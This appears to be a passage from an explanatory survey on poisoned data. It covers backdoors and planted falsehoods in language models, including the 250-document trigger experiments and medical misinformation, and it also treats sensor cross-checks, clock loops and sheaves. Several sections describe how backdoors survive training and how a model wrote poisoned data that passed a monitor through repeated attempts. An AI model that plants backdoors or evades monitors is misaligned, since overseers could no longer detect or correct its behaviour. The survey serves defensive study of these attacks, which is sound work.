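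A single false example is sometimes enough to distort a fitted rule. Suppose the plant's operator knows that the outlet reading should be x₁ + bx₂ and needs only to estimate b from the logs. A hundred accurate entries, each with a flow of 20 in the second pipe, give the correct value, b = 1. The second company then adds one false entry, which records a flow of 200 in its pipe and an outlet reading 240 above the first flow. Least squares weights each entry by the square of x₂, so the false entry counts as much as the hundred accurate ones, and b rises to 1.1. For flows of 10 and 20, the rule now predicts an outlet reading of 32 instead of 30.

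An operator who plotted this log would notice the flow of 200, but in a larger log the false entries can each look ordinary. Engineers usually test a learned rule on examples set aside before training. If the company doctored those examples too, the false rule will pass. Adding meters doesn't help either if the operator learns the rules for them from the same logs. The operator needs a fact from outside the logs, such as the conservation of water at the junction, which fixes b at 1.

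### General damage, particular falsehoods and backdoors

Some poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. One example is label flipping, in which the adversary attaches wrong labels to training examples (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*). This kind of poisoning is the easiest to discover because anyone who tests the model on trustworthy data will see the drop in accuracy.

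An adversary can also target a single belief and leave the rest of the model's knowledge intact. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted 1,025 incorrect biomedical facts by altering 1.1 per cent of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The model performed about as well as before on other biomedical tasks, so a general test can miss a planted falsehood, which only a question on that particular matter exposes. Because the researchers edited the weights directly, the experiment does not show how many false documents would have the same effect.

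A backdoor is even harder to find, because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a visual pattern, a word, a sentence or a style of writing. In the water plant, a backdoored rule might be correct except when meter B reads exactly 21.37, a value the second company can produce by adjusting its own pump. The operator could test the rule on thousands of readings without encountering that value.

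### The 250-document experiments

Developers first train a large language model on a huge body of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Earlier researchers assumed that an adversary controls a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that would be hundreds of millions of words, which suggested that poisoning becomes harder as models grow.

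Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The larger models received more text, as is normal, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set. They ran each configuration with three random seeds, training 72 models in all.

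The poisoned documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of its output, which measures how unpredictable a text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

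The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent of that for the largest. Souly and colleagues also further trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

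The pattern also held for fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed.

In 2025 it was still an open question whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages of training. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened theirs, but they did not test realistic fine-tuning afterwards. In November 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported on an experiment that included this step, by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, in *新研究发现AI模型规模越大越易被预训练数据投毒，干净数据后训练难清除后门*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned, then used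 only clean data to train them as agents that carry out commands on a computer.

The backdoor survived, and the larger models were more susceptible. In 32 attempts at each prompt, the agent built on the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once for 92.7 per cent of the test prompts that contained the trigger. If every attempt had the same chance of producing the command, that chance would be about 8 per cent. The backdoor never activated on ordinary requests.

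### Guarantees stated as a fraction

These results show a gap in guarantees based on the corruption fraction ε. Suppose a developer proves that a training method tolerates 0.01 per cent false text. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that allows 26 million false tokens, about sixty times as many as the 250 documents contained. The proof may be correct for the quantity it covers but give no protection against the backdoor.

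Robust statistics limits the damage that poisoned data can do to an average. Under its weakest common assumption, the error in a mean grows as √ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the data, so a share of 0.00016 per cent can shift the mean by roughly a thousandth of a standard deviation. The backdoored models are consistent with such a limit, since on average they behave almost exactly as they would without the poison. But the adversary aims to change their behaviour only when the trigger appears. Every training document that contains the trigger is false, so the corruption fraction among those documents is 1, far above the limit of one half. Adding clean documents without the trigger lowers the overall fraction but does not change the fraction among documents that contain it.

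A guarantee against poisoning should therefore state a number of poisoned documents, as control theorists do with q, and say which outputs it protects. For some behaviours, however, the number an adversary needs grows with the training set. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a favourable attitude towards a chosen religion and found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. A training set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. This may be because the attitude concerned ordinary questions, on which clean examples also influence the model, whereas no clean document contained the trigger in the 250-document experiments.

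A false statement about a drug conflicts with accurate statements elsewhere in the training data, whereas gibberish after a rare phrase contradicts nothing. If 10,000 accurate documents give the correct dose of a common drug, 250 false ones make up 2.4 per cent of the documents on the subject. If only 20 accurate documents discuss a rare drug, the same 250 make up 93 per cent. The experiments by Souly and colleagues do not show how a model resolves such a conflict, so the figure of 250 is a poor guide to how many documents it takes to plant a false fact. Obscure facts are probably the most vulnerable.

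### Checking medical answers against a knowledge graph

The most direct test of both planting false facts and detecting them from outside is a medical study that Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They implanted false medical information into a popular training dataset for language models, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on PSNet, a US government site about patient safety. NYU Langone, the hospital where some of the researchers work, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. That is one token in 100,000, which is between the smallest and largest shares in the 250-document experiments.

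Conventional benchmarks are a poor defence here because they sample a model's general medical knowledge, while the falsehoods concern selected topics. The researchers compared the model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical relations such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". A program extracts the relations stated in an answer, looks each one up, and flags any that the graph does not support. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a news article on the research, reports that the check could catch around nine-tenths of the harmful content.

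This check works because the graph does not depend on the poisoned model. Agreement from a second model trained on the same text would be weak evidence. Like a power grid's protected meters, the graph is a trusted reference, but it records only certain relations. When answers concern something the graph omits, such as a recent discovery or an unusual dose, the program must either accept them and miss some falsehoods or flag them and reject some truths. An adversary who knows the graph can choose falsehoods it doesn't cover, and the nine-tenths figure may not hold for those.

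A check that catches nine-tenths of harmful answers still lets about ten in every hundred reach a patient or doctor. Babatunde Carew, a physician who reviewed the study for JournalFeed, says its use of a single training dataset is a significant limitation.

The knowledge graph that anchors the check must also be free of poisoned data. Researchers build many biomedical knowledge graphs from published papers, often automatically. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigate whether a malicious actor could corrupt such a graph with text written by a language model. If the same false papers enter both the training data and the graph, the model's answer will agree with the graph and the check will miss the false claim.

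### Knowing where the data came from

Checking outputs addresses the effects of false data, but a developer can also try to keep false data out of the training set by recording the provenance of each example, meaning who produced it and who has handled it since. This defence assumes that the recorded sources are honest and that nobody altered the data on the way.

For pretraining, the assumption is hard to satisfy, since anyone can publish on the web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text of Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training set. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model. Fine-tuning data come from fewer sources, often outside contractors, but an adversary could infiltrate those.

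Developers also reuse one another's work. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report by Microsoft's security researchers, treats poisoning as a supply-chain problem. It describes how poisoned datasets and saved copies of poisoned models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's programs. Checking every document used for fine-tuning does not protect against a model that was compromised before the developer received it.

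Records of where training data came from are most useful after a developer discovers that a supplier was dishonest, because the developer can then find everything from that supplier and retrain without it. The records show who supplied an example, but not whether it is true, just as a correctly signed meter reading can be false.

### Filtering the examples

Most developers also screen training data for harmful or anomalous content. Filtering works only if false examples, individually or as a group, differ visibly from honest data, as they do in many known attacks. When Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on several earlier attacks, a language model acting as judge removed every poisoned example.

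The same filters failed against Phantom Transfer. Neither the judge nor a test for unusual word frequencies flagged more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. Detection hardly improved when the researchers told the judge exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted. They also had another model paraphrase every answer in the dataset, in case the influence lay in the precise wording.

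The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite thing in the target's category. Models trained on clean data almost never did. For comparison, the first column gives results after the researchers removed a random tenth of the data.

| Target | Random removal | Judge told of the attack | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
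| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing weakened the effect in every row but came close to stopping it only for Stalin. Spectral filtering, which looks for excess variance as the filter for robust means does, did not weaken the attack when tested on a smaller model. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on real samples of the poison, which no defender would have, and it stopped one attack out of four. Their main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which favours the attacker because a filter that removes a few per cent leaves only poisoned examples. But a version with a backdoor, in which half of the training data was clean, also survived.

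Removing the visibly bad parts of an example may not be enough either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) examines records of agents, some of which acted with harmful intent. Models trained on the full records leaked information in 24.9 per cent of tests. The rate was 24.6 per cent when the researchers deleted every harmful action before training, and 15.5 per cent when the records were harmless from the start. The deletion therefore didn't remove whatever caused the difference.

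An adversary who can practise against a filter has a further advantage. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production but make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it pursues harmful aims. Claude could query the monitor any number of times, and given enough attempts it succeeded. Even if each attempt has only a 1 per cent chance of passing, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's several defences, so the experiment measures the weakness of one filter under repeated attempts to pass it. They suggest using the examples Claude found to improve later monitors. *Alignment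 Forecasting* (2026) instead tries to improve screening by predicting misalignment from the training data.

All these filters examine data before training, and some judge each example or dataset on its own. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that judging data separately can mislead even a perfect examiner. They trained a small language model on 5,000 poisoned examples associated with answering in German, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt contained the trigger, and never otherwise. Training longer on the poisoned examples alone did not produce the effect, and using twenty times as many produced it at most 4 per cent of the time.

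Clarke and colleagues propose a statistical explanation. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears with a particular kind of task, so the model can learn to associate the planted habit with either one. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data, which is to associate the habit with the task, so the habit rarely carries over to ordinary conversation, where that task does not come up. The clean examples contain the task without the habit, which leaves only the trigger to account for it. In a simple regression model of this process, with constants that the researchers chose for illustration, 3 per cent of the habit carries over from 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76 per cent when 100,000 clean ones are added.

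A developer who trained a trial model on the suspect data alone would therefore find nothing wrong and might approve it. The experiments mostly used two small models and poisoned data that the researchers made themselves, so they don't show how common the effect is in practice. Unrelated clean data usually had little or no effect. But the examples showed that a developer can't always certify part of a training set as harmless without knowing what the rest contains.

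### Limiting the influence of each example

Robust training is meant to limit the effect of false examples that get into the training set. At each step of training, every example in a small batch pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the parameters move by the average push. In a batch of 100, one example with a push of 50 shifts the average by 0.5. If the trainer caps every push at 3, that example can shift the average by at most 0.03. Li and colleagues describe related defences that select the more reliable examples during training, including some from robust statistics.

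These methods assume that poisoned examples change the model unusually strongly or that clean examples counteract them. But small changes in the same direction add up over many steps, and clean examples don't counteract a backdoor if none contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that the attack was less efficient when each batch contained many poisoned examples, and they suspect that their models needed a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. If they are right, limiting how much each step can change the model would slow a backdoor but might not prevent it.

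A newer technique, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the suspect examples, openly asking for the unwanted behaviour. The model then tends to associate the behaviour with the instruction and to avoid it when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues found that the instruction can itself become a trigger. When the prompt included the instruction, a model trained on one-fifth inoculated and four-fifths clean examples gave misaligned answers 15.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for a model trained only on inoculated examples. Under an ordinary prompt the rate stayed near 4.5 per cent, about the same as before training. The technique therefore worked as intended in ordinary use, but a test using only ordinary prompts would have missed the misaligned answers that the instruction triggered.

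### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Voting gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the false examples look like. The developer divides the training data into k parts, trains one model on each, and returns the answer that most of the models give. The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on the example itself, so that adding one doesn't move others to different parts. Each false example then affects only one model. Levine and Feizi published a version of this defence in 2021.

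Suppose the leading answer gets v₁ votes and the next gets v₂. An adversary who adds or removes r examples can change at most r votes. Each change takes one vote from the leader and gives at most one to its rival, so the gap shrinks by at most 2r. The answer cannot change as long as

v₁ − v₂ > 2r.

If 18 of 25 models give one answer and 7 give another, the gap is 11 votes. Five false examples can reduce the vote to 13 against 12, which leaves the answer unchanged, but six could change it to 12 against 13. The developer can therefore certify this answer against any five additions or deletions, without knowing whether there were any. The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in the rule about 2q sensors.

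The certificate is expressed as a number of documents, which suits the 250-document experiments, but certifying against a large number requires many models. To certify an answer against 250 false documents, the gap must exceed 500, so the developer needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. Each would learn from about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, far smaller than any that Souly and colleagues trained. Questions on which small models disagree would get a weak certificate or none.

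In practice, a split might protect better than its certificate guarantees. If 250 poisoned documents fall evenly into 25 parts, each model sees about ten, and a hundred were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor in a full-sized model. That margin is unreliable, though, because fewer documents might be enough to poison a small model with little training data. Splitting also doesn't help against an attack whose success depends on the percentage of false data. If 40 per cent of the data are false, so are about 40 per cent of each part, and all the models learn the same false pattern.

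If all the voting models start from one pretrained model, the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data, and a backdoor from pretraining affects every vote. The certificate also guarantees only that a few false examples did not determine the answer, which can still be wrong if the unpoisoned data are wrong.

### Inspecting the trained model

Auditors can also examine the finished model for signs of poisoning by questioning it, putting it in simulated situations, or looking at its internal activity. They don't need access to the training data, but they must be able to trigger the planted behaviour or recognise its traces.

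Audits can work when the model does not hide what it has learned. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models that other researchers had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and did not flag either of the two harmless ones.

Draganov and colleagues had mixed results when they tried to detect their own poisoned models. When they asked the models directly about their preferences, a judge flagged the poisoned model as suspicious in every test, but also flagged a clean one in 30 per cent of tests. An automated tool that conducts longer interrogations barely distinguished the two. Direct questioning also became much less effective when the attitude appeared only after a trigger.

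A trigger is harder to find when the model has learned it more precisely. In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, an instruction that only resembled the trigger produced misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for the untrained model, so an auditor who guessed roughly right would have seen a trace of it. Souly and colleagues planted more exact backdoors for switching languages and answering harmful requests. Phrases similar to the trigger rarely activated them, so an auditor's close guess would usually have revealed nothing.

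## Global consistency: loops, conservation laws and sheaves

Training examples that look harmless individually can do harm together, and a set of reports can similarly contain a contradiction that no single report reveals. Suppose one witness says Anna and Ben were in the same room at noon, a second says Ben and Carl were, and a third says Anna and Carl were in different rooms. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot, so an investigator who compares them in pairs finds nothing wrong. Global consistency requires a single state that fits all the data, which is a stronger condition than agreement between neighbouring pieces.

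### When pairwise checks are enough

Heng (2026) states in *Global Coherence*, a study of teams of AI agents, that agreement between neighbouring pieces guarantees a consistent whole exactly when the overlaps between the pieces form a join tree, which is a network without loops. An analyst can assemble such a network one piece at a time, checking each new piece only against a neighbour already in place. In a loop, the last piece must also fit the first, and it may not, even if each piece agreed with the one before it.

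Heng gives the example of a steel beam whose length three agents record in metres, millimetres and inches. Suppose the conversion from millimetres to inches divides by 25 instead of 25.4. This conversion looks plausible on its own, but 1 metre becomes 1,000 millimetres, then 40 inches, and then 1.016 metres when converted back for the first agent.

Contradictions of this kind are common in real data. Heng examined 45 public networks that match the terms of different vocabularies pair by pair. In 23 of them, the matches together implied that two different terms in one vocabulary meant the same thing, which no pairwise check could detect. AI agents that each saw only part of the material produced such collisions in 9 of 40 tasks. A pairwise check flagged nothing, while a check of the whole network removed all nine but somewhat reduced the quality of the repairs. These were honest mistakes,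 so the figures show how often pairwise checks miss errors, not how well a network check resists an adversary.

Conservation laws also constrain a system as a whole. *Modeling and Detecting False Data Injection Attacks against Railway Traction Power Systems* (2017) describes an electric railway in which nobody cross-checked the readings from different trains. In its example, the currents at four points on the line are −2,218.8, 3,079.2, 1,338.0 and −2,198.4 amperes, which add up to zero because charge doesn't accumulate on the line. Any three of the currents could take any values without violating this law, so a monitor needs all four readings to apply it. The paper proposes a monitor that tests the readings from all the trains together against the physics of the power system.

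A limit on total use works the same way. In one of Heng's experiments, three agents shared a limit of 20 command runs, and each had good reasons for every run it used. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials, and in four out of five when the agents could see the running total. The overruns stopped only when the software around the agents enforced the limit.

Pairwise comparison is still useful when every sensor measures the same quantity. *To Fuse or Not to Fuse* (2023) compares the position estimates of four sensors on a flying robot and puts the disagreements in a table. If one sensor fails, the values in its row and column rise while the rest stay low, so the high values form a cross. The robot can then exclude that sensor, if more than two are available. But an adversary who controls two of the four could make them agree with each other, and the table would then show two agreeing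 pairs, with no way to tell which is honest.

### Clocks that contradict each other around a loop

Suppose that three stations, A, B and C, compare their clocks, and that the offset from A to B is the number of minutes by which B's clock is ahead of A's. The offsets are 3 from A to B, 4 from B to C and −7 from C to A. They add up to zero, as they must, because

(B − A) + (C − B) + (A − C) = 0.

Suppose the report for B to C is 6 instead of 4. Both stations may have signed it, and no other report concerns that pair, so a pairwise check finds nothing wrong. But the sum around the loop is now 2 instead of 0, so at least one report is false. The sum doesn't show which one, because lowering any of the three by 2 would bring it back to 0.

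A fourth clock, D, lets an operator locate the error. If the stations compare all six pairs, the comparisons form four triangles, ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. Suppose only the comparison of A with B is false, by 8 minutes. ABC and ABD then fail to close by 8 minutes, while ACD and BCD close. ABC and ABD share only the A–B comparison, so an operator who knows that at most one comparison is false can identify A–B as the false one and calculate its correct offset from the others.

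This agrees with the earlier rule that the number of false measurements must be less than d/2. Resetting one clock changes three of the six comparisons and resetting two changes four, so d is 3 and the operator can correct one false comparison. Two false comparisons can mislead the operator. Suppose an adversary makes clock A appear 5 minutes further ahead in its comparisons with B and C, but not with D. Triangle ABC still closes, because the two errors cancel, while ABD and ACD fail. The operator blames A–D because both failed triangles include it, although it is A's only correct comparison. If the adversary also shifts A–D by the same 5 minutes, every triangle closes and the operator can't detect the error.

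In larger networks, an adversary can shift any group of clocks by controlling all the comparisons between that group and the rest. So d is the smallest number of comparisons whose removal would split the network in two. If a station compares its clock with only one other, d is 1, however many comparisons the other stations make.

An operator cannot determine the correct time only by comparing the network's clocks with each other, even if none of the comparisons is false. Moving every clock forward by an hour leaves the offsets between them unchanged, so the operator needs at least one clock that is known to be right.

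### Group synchronisation

Clock comparison is a case of group synchronisation, the problem of recovering the states of many objects from measurements of how pairs of them differ. The states may be times, labels or rotations. For rotations, the loop condition is that carrying out all the measured turns around a loop in order must restore the original orientation. Lerman and Shi (2019), in *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing*, list uses in mapping, where a robot works out its own position as it explores, and in image reconstruction. Software that builds a three-dimensional model from photographs estimates how each camera was turned relative to others, then has to find one set of orientations that fits those estimates. Researchers who image molecules face the same problem. False comparisons in these fields are mostly honest errors, such as matching two different windows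 that look alike.

The direct approach is to find the largest set of comparisons that are consistent with one another, but this is NP-hard for most groups of interest. An earlier shortcut accepted every comparison in a loop that nearly closed. Lerman and Shi point out that this shortcut can fail against malicious corruption, because false comparisons can cancel, as they did in triangle ABC.

Their own method estimates how far each comparison is from the truth, which they call its corruption level. It relies on a simple fact about triangles. If two of the comparisons in a triangle are correct, the amount by which the triangle fails to close is exactly the error in the third. The method works as follows:

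1. For every triangle, compute the cycle inconsistency, which is the amount by which the triangle fails to close.
2. As a first estimate of each comparison's corruption level, take the average inconsistency of the triangles that contain it.
3. For each comparison, weight its triangles by how clean their other two comparisons currently look. One version drops a triangle if either of the other two has an estimated corruption above a threshold. Another lowers the weight exponentially as those estimates rise.
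4. Estimate each corruption level again as the weighted average of the inconsistencies, make the weighting stricter, and return to step 3.

This is a form of message passing, because information goes back and forth between comparisons and triangles. With four clocks and an A–B comparison that is off by 8 minutes, the first estimates are 8 for A–B, 0 for C–D and 4 for each of the other four comparisons. If the threshold is 5, the next round leaves triangles containing A–B out of the estimates for the other comparisons. Those estimates all fall to 0, while A–B stays at 8.

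Lerman and Shi prove that the method recovers every corruption level exactly if bad triangles are rare enough. For a given comparison, a triangle is bad if at least one of its other two comparisons is false. Let λ be the largest share of bad triangles that any comparison has. The threshold version succeeds if λ is below 1/4 and the exponential version if λ is below 1/5, whatever the false values are. The proofs assume that honest comparisons are exact and that differences are bounded, as they are for angles.

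The limit of 1/4 comes from a short argument. Suppose every estimate is currently within t of the truth, and t is also the threshold. A comparison that passes the threshold can then be off by at most 2t. A bad triangle contains at most two such comparisons, so its estimate for the third is off by at most 4t, while a good triangle's estimate is exact. If fewer than a quarter of the triangles are bad, the average error is less than t, so the next round can use a lower threshold, and the errors shrink by a constant factor in each round.

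The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With four clocks and one false comparison, one of the two triangles containing A–C is bad, so λ is 1/2, yet the method found the error in one round. The threshold version needs at least seven clocks for the guarantee to cover a single false comparison.

How the false comparisons are distributed matters more than how many there are. With 101 clocks and all 5,050 comparisons, d is 100, so no method is guaranteed to correct 50 false comparisons in arbitrary places, since they might all involve the same clock. But if each clock is involved in only 12 false comparisons, λ is at most 24/99, just under 1/4, and the method is guaranteed to find all 606 false comparisons.

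Random errors are much easier to handle than coordinated ones. Lerman and Shi prove that, in randomly connected networks with enough objects, the method recovers the truth with high probability for any share of randomly corrupted comparisons below 100 per cent. If 90 per cent of the comparisons are random, only about 1 per cent of the triangles containing a given genuine comparison have two other genuine comparisons. Those triangles all close exactly, while the rest give scattered results. An adversary can instead make the false comparisons agree with each other.

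Honest comparisons are rarely exact. If each can be off by up to δ, the threshold version with well-chosen thresholds estimates the corruption levels to within about 2δ/(1 − 4λ). This bound is about 3.3δ for λ = 0.1 and grows without limit as λ approaches 1/4.

### Sheaves: comparing different kinds of data

Clock offsets are all the same kind of data, but investigators often have to combine different kinds, such as a radar track, a compass bearing and a photograph. A sheaf is a mathematical structure that specifies how such data must fit together. Robinson (2016), in *Sheaves are the canonical data structure for sensor integration*, builds one by listing the values each source could report and defining maps that convert data from different sources into a common form wherever the sources describe the same thing.

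In the pipe example, one office might hold the readings of meters A and B, and another the reading of the outlet meter C. The map adds A and B, and the second office compares the sum with C. The data held by all the sources together are called an assignment. An assignment that passes every comparison exactly is called a global section. The readings 10, 20 and 30 form a global section, but 10, 20 and 36 do not. The maps need not be linear or even numerical. One of Robinson's maps counts the coins in a photograph, so that the photograph can be checked against a written list.

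Ordinary curve fitting also has this form. In *Statistical Sheaf Modeling Methods for Measuring Qualia Structures*, Dietz and Robinson (2026) treat a straight line through four points as a hidden state with four maps, each predicting the height of one point. Fitting the line means choosing the state whose predictions disagree least with the data. They also observe that data test a hypothesis only where two or more items predict the same thing, so a data point that nothing else predicts cannot be contradicted.

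Real data rarely agree exactly, so Robinson measures disagreement by the consistency radius, the largest difference between any datum and the value that another datum predicts for it. For the readings 10, 20 and 36, the two pipe readings add up to 30 but the outlet reading is 36, so the radius is 6. Robinson proves that if no map magnifies a change by more than a factor K, data with a consistency radius of r are at least r/(1 + K) away from every global section. Changing A and B by 1 each can change their sum by 2, so K is 2 here, and at least one reading must change by 2 or more to make the data consistent. The least-squares flows of 12, 22 and 34 change each reading by exactly 2.

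Dietz and Robinson turn the radius into a statistical test. They calculate the probability that data from a single state would disagree at least as much as the actual data do. A very low probability suggests that no single state produced the actual data. Like the residual test, this test requires a model of the errors in honest data.

### A search for a crashed airliner

Robinson applied the method to a simulated search for a crashed airliner. The sources were the flight plan, air traffic control radar, two radio direction finders, a satellite image and a field office that collected the reports. One map predicts the crash site from the last known position, velocity and time of the crash. Others turn that location into the compass bearings the direction finders should report. Robinson then fused the data by replacing them with a nearby global section, and compared the resulting crash site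 with the true one.

| Simulated errors | Consistency radius | Error before fusion | Error after fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors only | 15.7 km | 16.1 km | 2.0 km |
| One direction finder biased by 2° | 11.6 km | 17.3 km | 8.4 km |
| The same bias and a wrong velocity | 152 km | 193 km | 74.4 km |

Fusion brought the estimate closer to the crash site in all three cases. In the second case, the individual disagreements also revealed the source of the problem, because the unusually large ones all involved the biased direction finder. The overall radius was a poorer guide, because it was smaller with the biased instrument than without it. The study simulated each case only once, and none of the errors came from an adversary.

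*A Sheaf Theoretical Approach to Uncertainty Quantification of Heterogeneous Geolocation Information* (Joslyn, Praggastis and colleagues, 2019) tested sheaves in the field. The team tracked three wild black bears and six hidden dummy collars around Asheville, North Carolina, using satellite positions, radio bearings and written descriptions of landmarks. Besides the consistency radius, they computed a consistency filtration, which shows which groups of sensors agree as the tolerance rises. A conventional Kalman filter also recovered the locations and the accuracy of the sensors. Once the team had converted all the data to common coordinates, the filter's model had the same structure as the sheaf, so the sheaf's advantage in this study was that it could also handle unconverted data.

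### What cohomology shows before any data arrive

The maps of a sheaf determine which data would count as consistent, so an analyst can look for weaknesses before collecting any data. When the local data are lists of numbers and the maps are linear, the analyst can use linear algebra to compute the set of all global sections. Mathematicians call this set H⁰, the zeroth cohomology. In the pipe example, H⁰ is the plane of readings for which A + B = C.

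H⁰ contains all the data that honest, exact sources could produce and every falsification that a consistency check cannot detect. The sum of two members of H⁰ is also in H⁰, so adding a falsification from H⁰ to the data creates no new disagreement. On a power grid, these are the falsifications of the form a = Hc, which *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) also describes as undetectable. The operator can list the sources an adversary might reach and check whether any member of H⁰ changes only those.

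For a network, *Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems* (2025) defines the first cohomology, H¹, by taking all the values that the links could carry and discounting those that some set of data at the nodes would produce. Suppose each node is a clock and each link carries the offset between two clocks. With four clocks and all six comparisons, the links could carry any six numbers, but the offsets that real clock times can produce have only three dimensions, because one clock serves as the reference. H¹ therefore has 6 − 3 = 3 dimensions, so the offsets must satisfy three independent loop conditions. If the clocks form a chain, A–B–C–D, with only three comparisons, H¹ is zero and any false offset fits some set of clock times. H⁰ has one dimension in both networks, which corresponds to shifting all the clocks by the same amount.

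A nonzero H¹ thus helps the clock operator, who can use the loops to catch false reports, but Robinson treats it as a warning that data may agree locally and still not fit together. In his example, processing the data creates this problem. Two cameras' views overlap in two separate regions. If an analyst compares the raw images, H¹ is zero. If software first reduces the images to the probability that an object is on the left, in the middle or on the right, H¹ has one dimension, because the two middle regions can have different probabilities but the model allows only one. Robinson therefore recommends combining data as close to the sensors as possible.

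Yokoyama (2026), in *Relative Obstructions and Spectral Diagnostics for Sheaves on Cell Complexes*, adds a comparison with an outside reference rather than treating a nonzero H¹ as proof of an obstruction by itself. In one example, each node in a ring holds two numbers. A reference that covers both numbers detects every kind of loop inconsistency, but a reference that covers only the first misses one kind. The ring's internal structure is the same in both cases, so studying it alone cannot show how much the reference covers. An operator choosing a trusted reference therefore has to check which parts of the data it can contradict.

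### The sheaf Laplacian

Much recent work uses the sheaf Laplacian, L = δᵀδ, where δ is the matrix that maps the local data x to the list of disagreements. The quantity xᵀLx is the sum of the squared disagreements, and it is zero exactly when the data belong to H⁰. In the pipe example, δ is the single row (1, 1, −1), so the readings 10, 20 and 36 give (10 + 20 − 36)² = (−6)² = 36.

Hernández and Sánchez-Soto (2026), in *The Sheaf Laplacian*, propose using this sum to detect faulty sensors. A faulty sensor disagrees with its neighbours, so the links around it contribute most of the total, even if its reading is within the normal range. They report no experiments. The method should work for an isolated fault, but it cannot detect coordinated readings that stay within H⁰.

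Sources can also use the Laplacian to fuse their data without a central computer. Each source repeatedly adjusts its data to reduce disagreement with its neighbours, according to dx/dt = −αLx, where α sets the speed. The data converge to the nearest global section. *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination via Sheaf-ADMM* (2026) applies sheaves to networks of hundreds of agents, in which neighbours need to agree only on the parts of their states that concern them both. *Multi-Agent System Identification with Nonlinear Sheaf Diffusion* (2026) extends the Laplacian to nonlinear disagreements.

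### Fusion can spread a lie

The nearest global section is the least-squares answer, so using it to fuse data spreads the error from a false report over the honest sources, as happened with the three water meters. With four clocks and an A–B comparison that is false by 8 minutes, least squares moves clocks A and B by 2 minutes each in opposite directions. Four correct comparisons then appear to be wrong by 2 minutes. The fused data are perfectly consistent, so anyone who receives only those data can't tell that the sources disagreed.

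Robinson's third case shows how far fusion can move honest data. The flight plan, the radar and the field office agreed on the airliner's last known position to within about 3 km, at a longitude near 70.6° west. Fusion moved that position about 420 km, to 75.8° west, although it improved the estimate of the crash site. The shift was so large partly because of how it was calculated. By the paper's definition, the field office's original report gave a global section within 152 km of all the data, so the numerical search apparently did not find the nearest one.

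The remedy is to look for false data before fusing. Lerman and Shi suggest removing the comparisons with high estimated corruption, or running least squares with weights that favour the clean ones. The ℓ1 method also helps. For the four clocks, the total disagreement is 8 for the true times and 12 for the least-squares times, so the true times score better under ℓ1. All of these methods need enough loops to locate the false data. The operator of the plant with three meters can only report that the readings conflict, and passing on the three original readings is safer than passing on a consistent set that hides the conflict.

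### A wrong model condemns honest data

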